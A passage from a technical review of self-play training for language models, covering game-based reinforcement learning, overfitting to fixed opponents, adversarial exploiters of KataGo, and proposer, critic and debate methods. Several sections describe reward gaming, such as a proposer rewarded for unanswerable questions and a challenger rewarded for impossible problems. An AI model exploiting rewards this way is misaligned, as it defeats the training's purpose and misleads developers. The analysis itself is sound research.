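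Because *φ* multiplies *A*_game, it oddly penalizes a losing player more for reasoning abstractly. If two players lose with *A*_game at −0.7 and *ψ* is zero for both, the one who reasoned abstractly gets the full −0.7, while the one who relied on a card-specific rule gets 0. So *φ* makes the model learn more from abstract reasoning after both wins and losses, and encourages such reasoning only to the extent that it wins. Only *ψ* rewards a way of reasoning regardless of the result.

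STRATAGEM raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on SPIRAL's eight tests from 33.1 to 43.3. Feng and colleagues also ran SPIRAL's published code under the same conditions and got 37.5, 5.8 points less than STRATAGEM. Without *ψ*, STRATAGEM averaged 40.8. On the programming test HumanEval, the untrained model scored 67.9, SPIRAL 77.4 and STRATAGEM 77.9. Game training therefore seems to help with code too, but STRATAGEM's new scores added only 0.5 points to SPIRAL's result.

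This rerun is also the closest thing to an independent replication of SPIRAL, and its gain was 4.4 points instead of 10.5. Computing power may explain much of the gap, since Feng and colleagues used about 30 GPU-hours on A100s, while Liu and colleagues used about 200 on the faster H100. STRATAGEM's 43.3 is still below the 44.5 that Liu and colleagues reported for plain SPIRAL, so STRATAGEM may help a model learn faster without raising the level it can reach.

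STRATAGEM's advantage is likely to be smaller in practice for two other reasons. Eleven questions on AIME and AMC account for about two-thirds of its lead. Feng and colleagues tried five values for the weight on *ψ* and reported 0.2 as the best on these same tests. The other four values gave average scores between 38.9 and 41.7, so choosing the best value probably inflated the result.

STRATAGEM also reintroduces a learned judge, which game rewards had made unnecessary. Scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash largely matched GPT-4's, and five human annotators rated STRATAGEM's reasoning as more abstract than SPIRAL's, so the scores measure something that readers recognise. But a model can use abstract vocabulary without reasoning correctly. Feng and colleagues present one poker example as a success, although its numbers are inconsistent. The model holds the jack, faces a bet and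 writes an "expected value analysis" in which folding costs nothing and calling risks two chips. If the chip already in the pot counts, folding costs one chip, and if it doesn't, calling risks only one.

### Better formatting

Some of the gains may have little to do with strategy. A program that marks a mathematics test has to find the final answer, and a base model may put it in the wrong place or keep writing after it. SPIRAL requires moves in a fixed format, which is useful practice for such tests.

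The game records suggest that the model had a lot to learn about making legal moves. Before training, SPIRAL's self-play games lasted 1.7 moves on average, and by step 128 they lasted 7.6. Winning tic-tac-toe takes at least five moves, so many early games probably ended because of an illegal or unreadable move. Results on Pig Dice, a game of repeated dice rolls that was not in the training, also suggest this. Qwen3-4B-Base beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 0.2% of Pig Dice games, but won about 98% after training on any one of SPIRAL's three games. An ordinary instruction-tuned model won 97.6%. Tic-tac-toe does teach a model to reply with a legal move, though it is unlikely to teach much about dice.

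Test conditions also affect the starting score. Liu and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B-Base at 73.4 on MATH500 before any training, and Feng and colleagues measured it at 65.8. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, measured it at 56.4. After each group trained the model with its own method, the scores were 78.2, 76.0 and 74.0. The untrained scores differ by 17 points and the trained ones by only about 4, so the size of the reported gain depends largely on the untrained model's score under each group's test conditions.

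Li and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of formatting. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on game positions and correctly formatted moves, with the reasoning removed. Its average over their 13 tests fell from 45.5 to 28.8, so the format alone is not enough. However, this training also taught the model to answer without reasoning, which could hide a real benefit from better formatting.

### Ability the base model already had

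Another possibility is that game training brings out abilities the model acquired in pretraining. Base models have seen many worked solutions but don't reliably produce them. This would explain why base models gain the most, and why models that have already learned to use those abilities gain little.

Earlier research on "spurious rewards" had suggested that even random rewards might strengthen useful behaviour in a base model. Liu and colleagues found that training against an opponent that moves at random did not help, so a purely random reward is an unlikely cause of the gains from game training. But a meaningful reward could still work by bringing out abilities the model already had instead of teaching new ones.

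The speed of the improvement supports this view. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's games, nearly all of the benefit came from the first 1,000 or so examples, which raised its score to 62.3. That seems too few examples for a model to learn logic or mathematics from scratch.

The content of the games still matters. With the number of examples held constant, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5. The improvements were largest in logic puzzles and in keeping track of changing positions, the skills that games exercise most. Li and colleagues' new games helped with mathematics more than SPIRAL's did, but many of them give practice in arithmetic, which is needed to work out the score. That makes the gain less surprising than a general skill carrying over from tic-tac-toe to algebra would be.

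### Would other training do as well?

The most important alternative explanation for gains from self-play is that any good reinforcement learning would produce them. An experiment could test this by training copies of the same model on games against themselves, mathematics problems, or single-player puzzles, with verifiable rewards for the problems and puzzles. Each group would get equal compute and equally careful tuning. If the games improved reasoning more than the puzzles did, that would suggest that having an opponent helps. If the two did equally well, the remaining argument for games would be that they provide endless practice.

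Liu and colleagues report part of this comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with verifiable rewards on about 12,000 mathematics problems and reached 46.0, against 44.5 for SPIRAL. They don't say how much compute the mathematics run used, so this is not an equal-compute test. Training on games, with no mathematics problems, still raised the score by 10.5 points, against 12 for mathematics training. This is impressive, but we would also expect it if most of the gain came from reinforcement learning in general.

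Training on both games and mathematics did slightly better, scoring 46.5 with games first and 48.1 with mathematics first. Games may therefore add something that mathematics problems don't, but the combined runs had an extra stage of training. A fair control would spend that stage on more mathematics.

Li and colleagues controlled the amount of training data more carefully, although for imitation and not for reinforcement learning. They had Qwen3-32B play SPIRAL's games and solve ordinary reasoning problems, and trained four models on equal amounts of each. They then continued with self-play on SPIRAL's games, starting from the models that had imitated play. These are the averages over 13 tests:

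| Model | Before training | After imitating non-game reasoning | After imitating SPIRAL's games | After further self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 63.8 |

Three of the models gained about as much from imitating a stronger model on games as on ordinary problems. Self-play then added only 0.2 to 1.9 points. The first row suggests that much of SPIRAL's original 10.5-point gain is available more directly by imitating a stronger model, though SPIRAL works without one. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct had room to improve, since it gained more than 10 points from ordinary problems, but it gained nothing from the games.

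Molfetta and colleagues trained small networks to play four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello, through self-play and lookahead search. A program then turned the search records into text that compares the best move with an alternative and shows the opponent's likely reply. The language model learned from this text without playing the games itself. A frozen copy of the model was given the search record and guided the model's own answers word by word.

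Qwen3-4B-Base's average on SPIRAL's six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6 after it trained on records of an expert player's search, without playing any games itself. When Molfetta and colleagues replaced those records with short explanations from a bot that follows simple fixed rules, the model still reached 33.9, which preserved nearly four-fifths of the gain. This base model could therefore improve substantially at mathematics without playing an opponent or studying expert play or search.

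The same method did much less for models that had already learned to reason or follow instructions. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B gained 3.1 points with its reasoning mode off, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.3 points. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B's win rate in games that were not in its training rose from 53.7% to 62.7%, but its mathematics average rose only from 74.9 to 75.0.

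## Why training against one fixed opponent fails to generalise

In self-play, the opponent changes whenever the model does. A simpler arrangement is to train against a fixed opponent, such as another company's chatbot or a conventional game program. The model may then learn that opponent's weaknesses, which other opponents may not share. Experiments mostly support this concern, though the evidence is weaker than some researchers suggest, and self-play has a version of the same problem.

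### A best response to one player

An opponent that never changes is in effect part of the environment, like the dice in backgammon. The model is then solving a single-agent problem, and the solution is a best response to that opponent's habits.

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half of the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, each choice earns on average:

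- Paper: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = +0.25
- Rock: 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = 0
- Scissors: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25

The best response is to play paper every time, because playing rock or scissors even once lowers the average score. Even if the opponent plays rock 34% of the time and the other two 33% each, always playing paper is still the best response, though it earns only 0.01 per round.

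In rock-paper-scissors, a model that chooses all three moves with equal probability averages zero against any opponent. If training teaches it to always choose paper, its reward against the training opponent rises from 0 to 0.25 per round, but its loss to an opponent trained to beat it rises from 0 to 1, because that opponent can play scissors every round. Results against the training opponent show the gain but not this larger loss.

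### Chasing the latest version

Self-play removes the fixed opponent, but it doesn't guarantee progress. Suppose the model is learning rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly trains to find the best response to its latest version. If it starts by always playing paper, it learns to always play scissors, then always rock, then always paper again. Each version beats the previous one in every game, yet after three rounds of training the model is back where it started.

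Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive, meaning A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Chess is closer to transitive, since a player who beats strong opponents usually beats weak ones too. Games with bluffing fall in between. For example, a player who never bluffs loses to one who folds to every bet. The player who folds loses to one who bluffs constantly, and the constant bluffer loses to one who calls.

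Keeping earlier versions as opponents can reduce this cycling. If a pool contains "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" in equal numbers, every move earns zero on average, so the model has no reason to favour one. Fictitious play applies the same principle by having each player respond to the other's past moves. Julia Robinson proved that in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the averages of the players' past choices approach an equilibrium. But the latest policy may still be "always paper", so this guarantee doesn't apply to a trainer who keeps only the final model.

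### SPIRAL with four kinds of opponent

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker in four runs, each against a different opponent: the model itself, a program that made random legal moves, Mistral-Small-3, and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. All four runs used the same settings and lasted 400 steps.

According to Liu and colleagues, training against the random opponent failed because the model could not reliably write moves in the required format. The random program never makes an illegal move, so the model can win only by writing a legal move on every turn. If a base model writes a legal move half of the time, its chance of writing five in a row is about 3%, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. As opponents, Mistral and Gemini sometimes made illegal moves, which gave the model a few early wins. A copy of the model makes even more illegal moves at the start, so some of the advantage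 of self-play here comes from having an opponent that is equally likely to make them.

The win rates during training look very different for Gemini and self-play:

| Training step | Win rate against Gemini when training against it | Win rate in self-play against the version from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The right-hand column, which Liu and colleagues take as confirmation that the opponent keeps up with the model, would look the same if the model had learned nothing. Any model wins half of its games against an identical copy, however well it plays, and a version from 16 steps earlier is nearly identical.

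Small advantages might still add up. If each version beat the one from 16 steps earlier 51% of the time, and these advantages accumulated as they do in chess ratings, the model after 400 steps would beat the original about 73% of the time. But if the versions formed a cycle, with later ones losing to some earlier ones, the model might have no advantage over the original. We can't tell from the self-play win rates which of these happened.

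The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, which shows that it learned something. It could have learned to make legal moves, to play better poker or to exploit Gemini's habits, and any of these would raise the win rate. Only tests on other tasks or opponents can provide evidence of overfitting.

On mathematics tests, the untrained model scored about 31%, the Gemini-trained model 35% and the self-play model 40%, so training against Gemini produced nearly half the improvement that self-play did. On general reasoning, the Gemini-trained model scored 42% and the self-play model 45%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, but the Gemini-trained model also won nothing at first, so it had less time to learn from success. A test against Mistral would help separate the two explanations. If the model had overfitted to Gemini, its results against Mistral would stall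 or fall while its win rate against Gemini kept rising.

### MARSHAL's results on other games

Yuan and colleagues compared how self-play and training against a fixed opponent affect performance on other games. They trained one model on tic-tac-toe through self-play and another against a fixed program that uses Monte Carlo tree search, which ran 100 simulations of possible continuations per move and picked the move with the best results. On a scale from 0 to 100, the fixed-opponent model scored 88.0 at tic-tac-toe when moving first, and the self-play model scored 75.3. On Connect Four, which neither model had practised, the fixed-opponent model scored 20.4 and the self-play model scored 30.7.

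The 88.0 comes from games against the same program that the model had trained against. Yuan and colleagues also tested the models against a stronger version with 1,000 simulations. These are the average results per game, where a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1:

| Test | Role | Untrained | Self-play | Fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, 100 simulations | First | 0.403 | 0.506 | 0.760 |
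| Tic-tac-toe, 100 simulations | Second | −0.629 | −0.358 | −0.161 |
| Tic-tac-toe, 1,000 simulations | First | −0.374 | −0.278 | −0.378 |
| Tic-tac-toe, 1,000 simulations | Second | −0.687 | −0.379 | −0.162 |
| Connect Four, 10 simulations | First | −0.462 | −0.387 | −0.593 |
| Connect Four, 10 simulations | Second | −0.912 | −0.703 | −0.887 |

When the fixed-opponent model moved first, it gained 0.357 against the program it had trained with and nothing against the stronger version, so it had clearly overfitted to its training opponent. When it moved second, it improved by about half a point against both. The difference may arise because a player moving first can learn to set traps that a shallow search misses, while a player moving second mostly learns to block, which works against any opponent.

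Averaged over the two roles, the fixed-opponent model scored slightly higher than the self-play model even against the stronger program (−0.27 versus −0.33). The evidence for self-play therefore comes mainly from the other games. Yuan and colleagues report eight scores on the five games that neither model had practised, and the fixed-opponent model scored lower than the self-play model on six of them. When moving first at Connect Four, it did worse than before training. It scored higher than the self-play model only in the two poker games, when moving second.

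In this experiment, the advantage of self-play also doesn't extend to ordinary reasoning tests. Working alone, the fixed-opponent model averaged 65.9 on the seven benchmarks and the self-play model averaged 63.5, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found.

Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison with Kuhn poker, using an opponent that plays an exact equilibrium strategy. The model trained against it scored zero in both roles at tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Leduc hold'em, and zero in both versions of Hanabi. They interpret these scores as a collapse of strategy caused by overfitting.

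Invalid output is a more likely cause. A reply in the wrong format immediately loses the game or, in Hanabi, ends it with no points. Even a poor player would occasionally draw at tic-tac-toe or play a correct card in Hanabi, but this model lost every board game and never scored in Hanabi. In Leduc hold'em it lost 1.12 chips per game when moving first and 1.00 when moving second, close to the one chip that each player must put in at the start. It still answered 94% of grade-school word problems correctly, so it had not lost its ability to reason. It may have kept replying with moves from Kuhn poker.

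This model also gained no advantage over its own training opponent. It scored 76.2 moving first and 15.6 moving second, compared with 79.0 and 22.5 for self-play. An equilibrium player has no habits to exploit, so training against one may teach a model little beyond avoiding obvious mistakes. The self-play model had also practised only Kuhn poker but could still play the other games, so the choice of opponent may have contributed to the failure, although the zeros are weak evidence about strategy.

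### Self-play can overfit too

Schipper, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PillagerBench*, had teams of two language model agents compete in two-minute games in the video game Minecraft. Their own system, TactiCrafter, uses GPT-4o without changing its weights. After each game, it revises written notes on its tactics, how the game works and what the other team seems to be doing, and reads them before the next game.

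The researchers had two copies of TactiCrafter play each other 20 times in each of two scenarios. Every five games, they tested one copy against a set of simple built-in opponents. In Mushroom War, where each team mostly tends its own mushrooms, the tested copy went from losing by an average of 8 points to losing by 1.8 after 15 games. In Dash & Dine, where teams grow and cook food from shared farms, it went from winning by an average of 3 points to losing by 5.2 after 20 games.

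For example, one team did well in game 17 by harvesting sweet berries, and the other team responded in game 18 by destroying the berry bushes. Destroying bushes makes sense against a team that harvests berries, but it wastes time against a built-in opponent that bakes cakes.

Schipper and colleagues conclude that self-play helps when the opponent's strategy matters little, but a second experiment makes this explanation less certain. TactiCrafter played five games against one built-in opponent, then a sixth against either the same opponent or a different one. In Dash & Dine, it finished 2.7 points ahead of the familiar opponent and 2.0 behind an unfamiliar one. In Mushroom War, it finished 0.3 ahead and 3.7 behind. Changing the opponent therefore worsened the margin by about 4.8 points in Dash & Dine and 4.0 in Mushroom War. The opponent's strategy thus mattered nearly as much in Mushroom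 War, although the win rate there stayed at 33%.

These averages are also noisy. Each test during self-play consisted of one game against each of five opponents, repeated three times, and a single game could end with a lead of 26 points. The decline in Dash & Dine is large enough to be a warning, but three repetitions are too few to show how often it would happen.

Schipper and colleagues propose deleting the notes about the opponent before a new one arrives, while keeping the separate notes about how the game works. This would be difficult to do with a model's weights. The researchers also suggest removing sabotage from the agents' tactics until the agents know what the new opponent is doing.

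### Choosing stronger, weaker or equal opponents

In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the training opponent. Their method, SCO-PAL, has Qwen2-7B-Instruct play 1,000 rounds of each of six games, including Connect Four, Kuhn poker and Nim. It scores each move in each position by the share of games the player went on to win, so a move made ten times and followed by seven wins scores 0.7. Moves above 0.5 count as good. The model first learns to imitate the good moves, then is trained further to make them more likely and the bad ones less likely.

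The researchers had the model play against a random player, tree-search programs running between 5 and 1,000 simulations, and itself. Before training, it won 57% of its games against the random player and between 35% and 5% against the search programs. The researchers then trained a separate model on the games against each opponent, and tested each model against a random player, the 1,000-simulation search program, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model trained on self-play games had the highest average win rate, 50.1%, up from 32.2% before training.

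Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the games. Self-play produced the most distinct moves and the most even split between good and bad ones. A much stronger opponent wins repeatedly in similar ways, and the model finds few good moves to learn from. To test whether the amount of data or the balance was responsible, they duplicated examples from the games against the weakest search program until the totals matched those from self-play. Performance fell, and it fell by a further 3 points when they also matched the numbers of good and bad moves. This suggests that variety matters more than quantity or balance, although training repeatedly on the same examples can itself cause overfitting.

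An equal opponent is easier to learn from, but the resulting model can still be weak. The self-play model lost every game of Connect Four and Nim against the 1,000-simulation program. Its average win rate of 10.6% against this program came mostly from Kuhn poker, where luck often decides the result.

### Pools of earlier versions

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model against earlier versions of itself. It improved for two rounds, then slipped slightly in the third. They blame overfitting from repeated training, which could narrow the range of strategies the model uses. Cycling could produce a similar decline, and playing the final model against all the earlier ones would help to distinguish the two explanations.

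Training against a varied pool of opponents is called population training, and a pool of earlier versions is its simplest form. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, compared such a pool with ordinary self-play in a card game for four players, each trying to get rid of their cards first. The learner was a small network built for the game, not a language model. One version played only against its current self, another against saved earlier versions, and a third against "Smart", a program that follows hand-written rules. These are the final win rates when the other three seats were all held by the opponent named at the top, so 25% would be an equal share:

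| Training opponent | Random player | Greedy player | Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Earlier versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The network trained only against Smart did worst even against Smart. Overfitting alone doesn't explain this, since an overfitted network should at least beat the opponent it trained on. With unlimited training, the network could in principle learn a best response to Smart. Patwa suggests that Smart's fixed rules kept leading to the same kinds of position, so the network had too little experience of others. The network trained against the pool could already beat many of the older versions in it, so it learned less from playing them.

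The training runs also differed in how many decisions the network learned from, which could explain much of this result. In self-play the current network controlled all four seats and learned from every decision. Against Smart it controlled one seat, so the same number of games gave it roughly a quarter as many decisions. If the older versions also filled some of the seats, training against the pool had a similar disadvantage.

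The result for the pool is also uncertain. Each figure comes from one training run and 1,000 test games. If the two networks were equally good against Smart, chance alone would produce a gap of 2.9 points or more about one time in five. A second learning algorithm showed the same advantage for current self-play against all three opponents, which makes the direction of the result more credible. But training lasted at most 13 hours on a laptop, and a pool protects against forgetting and cycling, which may take longer to appear. None of the three test opponents was trained to find the networks' weaknesses, so the comparison can't show which network is harder to exploit.

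A league goes further by training some members of the pool to find weaknesses in others. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes the league DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. The main agents played against themselves, past versions and specialised opponents called exploiters, and they played more often against opponents that were harder to beat. Some exploiters trained only against the current main agents. An exploiter only has to expose flaws for the main agents to correct, not play well in general. AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. For language models, a league would require a lot of compute, since each member is another large model to train and run.

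### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

An exploiter can also be used to test a finished model. The tester freezes the model and trains the exploiter to beat it. Overfitting to this fixed opponent is the aim, because a more specialised exploiter reveals more of the model's weaknesses. The exploiter's winnings are a lower bound on the model's exploitability, since a better exploiter might win more.

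Tests against other kinds of opponent can miss such weaknesses, even if the opponent plays perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player chooses all three moves equally often, so every player averages zero against it, even one who always chooses paper. The Kuhn poker scores that Yuan and colleagues report have the same limitation, because the equilibrium opponent punishes outright mistakes but doesn't adapt to a player who bluffs too often or too rarely.

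The best-known example of a trained exploiter comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, an open-source program that learned through self-play and search, much as AlphaGo Zero did. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

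The attacker beat KataGo but was not a strong Go player, and an amateur among the researchers could beat it. KataGo easily beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. Strong human players also learned the attacker's strategy and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. Millions of games of self-play had not removed this weakness, probably because KataGo's copies had the same blind spot and so never exploited it.

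Later attempts to fix the weakness had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). One added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, another alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

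Go programs have exploitable weaknesses despite having had far more practice than any of the language models described above. A language model that has played a few thousand games against itself is therefore likely to have them too, even if it beats every opponent in a standard test.

In Kuhn poker, researchers could measure these weaknesses exactly without training an attacker. The two roles together face only 12 distinct decisions, such as whether to call a bet with a queen, so researchers could record how often the model bets or calls in each one and calculate the best response. Open argument has too many possible statements for this calculation, so they would have to train an attacker.

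## Learning from rival answers and criticism when answers can be checked

In mathematics, code and factual search, a model can write as freely as in an argument, but a program can still compare its final answer with a known one. An opponent can therefore set problems, criticise solutions or offer rival answers without a judge having to decide who argued better. Some systems give copies of a model different roles, with one setting problems or attacking solutions and the other responding. In others, copies with the same role debate a question, and the transcripts become training data.

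### One copy writes questions for the other

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, trained a model to answer factual questions with a search engine by having it write the questions as well. Each training step works like this:

1. The trainer picks an answer from a public dataset, such as the name of a person, and gives it to the model in the role of proposer.
2. The proposer searches for facts about it and writes a question that has this answer.
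3. Simple rules reject questions that are too short, contain the answer or involved no search.
4. The same model, now in the role of solver, tries to answer from the documents that the proposer found, mixed with four unrelated ones. If it fails, the trainer discards the question.
5. The solver then tries each remaining question several times, using the search engine and without those documents.
6. Each correct attempt earns the solver 1 point. The proposer's reward is the share of attempts that failed, so if the solver succeeds three times out of four, the proposer gets 0.25.

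Without step 4, the proposer could win by writing questions that have no answer. The unrelated documents prevent it from writing questions that are easy to answer from the pages it has read but impossible to answer from the whole of Wikipedia. For example, after reading five biographies, it could ask who was born earliest.

Nearly all of the improvement depended on this check. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 48.2% on simple questions and 36.5% on questions that combine several facts. Self-play raised these averages to 49.5% and 36.7% without the check, and to 60.0% and 41.6% with it.

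The proposer's reward still has a flaw. It is highest for questions the solver never answers correctly, but the solver learns nothing from them because all its attempts earn the same reward, which makes every advantage zero.

These are average scores over all seven tests, in per cent:

| Starting model | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 22.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5 | 49.5 |
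| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 55.1 | 58.5 |
| Search-R1-7B | 53.9 | 55.7 |

Search-R1 had already been trained to search using single-agent reinforcement learning, and it scored 53.9 before any self-play. Neither of the other 7-billion-parameter models reached that score even after self-play, so self-play looks more like a useful supplement to single-agent training than a replacement. Lu and colleagues describe their method as unsupervised, but it needs a supply of known answers.

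They also tested whether both roles need to learn. When they trained only the solver, it soon answered about 90% of the frozen proposer's questions, its scores on two of the tests rose and then fell, and it averaged 44.2. One would expect this overfitting with a fixed opponent. Surprisingly, training only the proposer raised the model's score on simple questions from 48.2 to 57.3, though its score on harder ones fell from 36.5 to 30.0. Writing questions is evidently good practice in searching, so some of the gain from full self-play may come from that practice rather than from an adapting opponent.

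### Criticism that may be true or false

In the Critic-Discernment Game, from *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the opponent attacks a solution instead of setting a problem. A prover attempts a mathematics problem, and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without correcting it. If the answer is right, a misleading critic invents a mistake. The prover has to decide whether to revise without being told which critic it has.

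Suppose the problem is the treasure chest puzzle. If the prover answers 560, the helpful critic might say that it subtracted 35 twice. If the prover answers 595, the misleading critic might say that it forgot to subtract 35 from the emeralds. Recounting the gems is the only way to tell which criticism is sound.

The prover's reward simplifies to

*R* = *c*₂ + *η* × *c*₁

where *c*₁ is 1 if its first answer is correct, *c*₂ is 1 if its final answer is correct, and *η* is a bonus for getting the answer right first time. The helpful critic earns 1 when the prover corrects a wrong answer, and the misleading critic earns 1 when the prover abandons a right one.

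In practice, the rewards only determine which texts the model learns to imitate. The trainer keeps a misleading criticism if it fools the prover in more than 75% of attempts, and a helpful one if it works in more than half. The prover learns from 10,000 examples each of correct first answers, successful resistance and successful correction. After one round, the trainer collects new games and retrains the original model on the data from both rounds.

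The single-agent comparison is unusually fair. Wang and colleagues used the same training budget for Expert Iteration, in which a model learns from its own correct solutions without any critic. Both methods started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Test | Untrained | Expert Iteration | Critic game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | 85.3 | 87.2 | 86.8 |
| MATH500 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 51.7 |
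| Finding errors in MATH500 solutions (F1 score) | 64.4 | 67.4 | 71.4 |
| Self-correction on word problems | −1.5 | −0.6 | +0.7 |
| Hardest MATH500 problems, after extra training in long reasoning | 25.3 | 22.8 | 29.7 |

The two methods are about equally good at solving problems, since a difference of 0.9 points on MATH500 is only four or five questions. The critic game did better at finding errors and at rechecking an answer without making it worse, which are close to the skills it trains. Its lead on the hardest problems suggests that these skills also help in long solutions, where a model has to detect its own false starts.

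Both critics are necessary for this. If every criticism is helpful, the prover can learn to revise every time, and if every criticism is misleading, it can learn never to revise, in both cases without reading the criticism. With only one kind of critic, the self-correction score on MATH500 fell below the untrained model's +1.0, to −0.5 without the misleading critic and −3.0 without the helpful one.

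Llama's MATH500 score was almost unchanged after the first round of training, at 49.0, and rose in the second. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the misleading critic, which was easy to resist before it had been trained. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct instead rose from 55.4 to 57.6 in the first round and slipped to 56.1 in the second.

### Why the supply of useful problems runs out

A model that writes its own problems can, in principle, practise indefinitely. R-Zero takes this idea further than Search Self-play because it needs no known answers. A challenger writes mathematics problems, a solver answers each one several times, and the solver's most common answer counts as correct. If *s* is the share of attempts that give this answer, the challenger earns min(*s*, 1 − *s*). This reward is highest when half the attempts agree, which is meant to indicate a problem at the limit of the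 solver's ability. The challenger loses reward for problems whose wording resembles others in the same batch.

Li, He and colleagues found in *R-Diverse* (2026) that the gains from R-Zero don't last. R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, but the score fell back to 42.9 by the fifth.

They blame a loss of diversity that R-Zero's penalty doesn't detect. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the challenger can return to problems that earned high rewards in earlier rounds. It also compares only the wording of problems. A problem about counting the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits is worded differently from one about cars, motorcycles and wheels, but the same pair of equations solves both.

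R-Diverse changes how the trainer measures repetition. Another model translates each problem into a short program with the names and story removed, and the trainer compares these programs with those from all earlier rounds. If *m* is the new problem's highest similarity to any old one and *a* is its average similarity to all of them, the additional penalty is

*P* = 0.5 × max(0, *m* − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, *a* − 0.25)

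A problem with *m* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.35 loses 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, half the maximum a challenger can earn for difficulty. Old problems also make up 30% of the solver's training data so that it doesn't forget how to solve them.

With these changes, the score rose in every round and reached 52.6 after five. The two methods were close after three rounds, at 50.7 and 49.1, so the main benefit is that training can continue for longer. The final score was 49.6 without the memory of earlier rounds and 50.5 without the comparison of programs, so either change alone seems to prevent most of the collapse.

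The share of problems that GPT-4o labelled as repeats rose from 71% to 84% under R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% under R-Diverse. These figures probably overstate repetition, because the researchers told GPT-4o to count any two problems that use the same technique as duplicates. The archive of old problems also grows every round, which makes a match more likely even if the way the challenger generates problems doesn't change. That could explain part of the rise under R-Zero, and it makes the fall under R-Diverse more impressive.

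Some problems have no solution. Li, He and colleagues print five number-theory problems, one from each round, as examples of increasing sophistication. The first is to find the smallest whole number whose square has twice as many divisors as the number. No such number exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors. The fifth-round problem requires a certain remainder to be prime for every divisor of a number, which is impossible because 1 is always a divisor and dividing by 1 leaves 0, which isn't prime. The second-round problem does have a solution, but it is just 1.

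Even when a problem is impossible, the solver's attempts can have a most common answer, which training then reinforces. The challenger may even be rewarded for posing such a problem, since the solver's attempts can split evenly on a nonsensical problem as well as on a hard one. R-Diverse doesn't fix this, because it still treats the solver's majority answer as correct. Absolute Zero, another system in the comparison, checks its answers by running code instead of relying on a vote. It scored 46.4 on the same tests, so a reliable check doesn't guarantee a larger gain.

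### Turning debates into training data

Three other methods start from multi-agent debate and aim to produce a single model that has learned something from the exchange.

*Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) has three copies of a model debate until they agree, or vote if they still disagree after five rounds. It then trains one model to reach the same answers alone. The model earns 2 points for a matching answer and up to half a point each for the right format and a short response.

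*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called MACA, which splits the final responses of three copies of a model into a majority and a minority. The most successful versions train the model to be more likely to produce the majority's reasoning and less likely to produce the minority's, so it learns from whole solutions as well as final answers.

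*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, which trains a model on problems with known answers. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the trainer picks two of them, usually one with the most common answer and one with the runner-up. The model then reads both, one presented as its own earlier answer and the other as a rival's, and writes several new solutions. Training rewards correct answers in both stages.

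| Method | What counts as correct | What training reinforces | Change for one model answering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, Train, Evolve | The copies' agreed or majority answer | Matching answers, format and brevity | +6.1 to +13.9 on GSM-Plus, over the untrained model |
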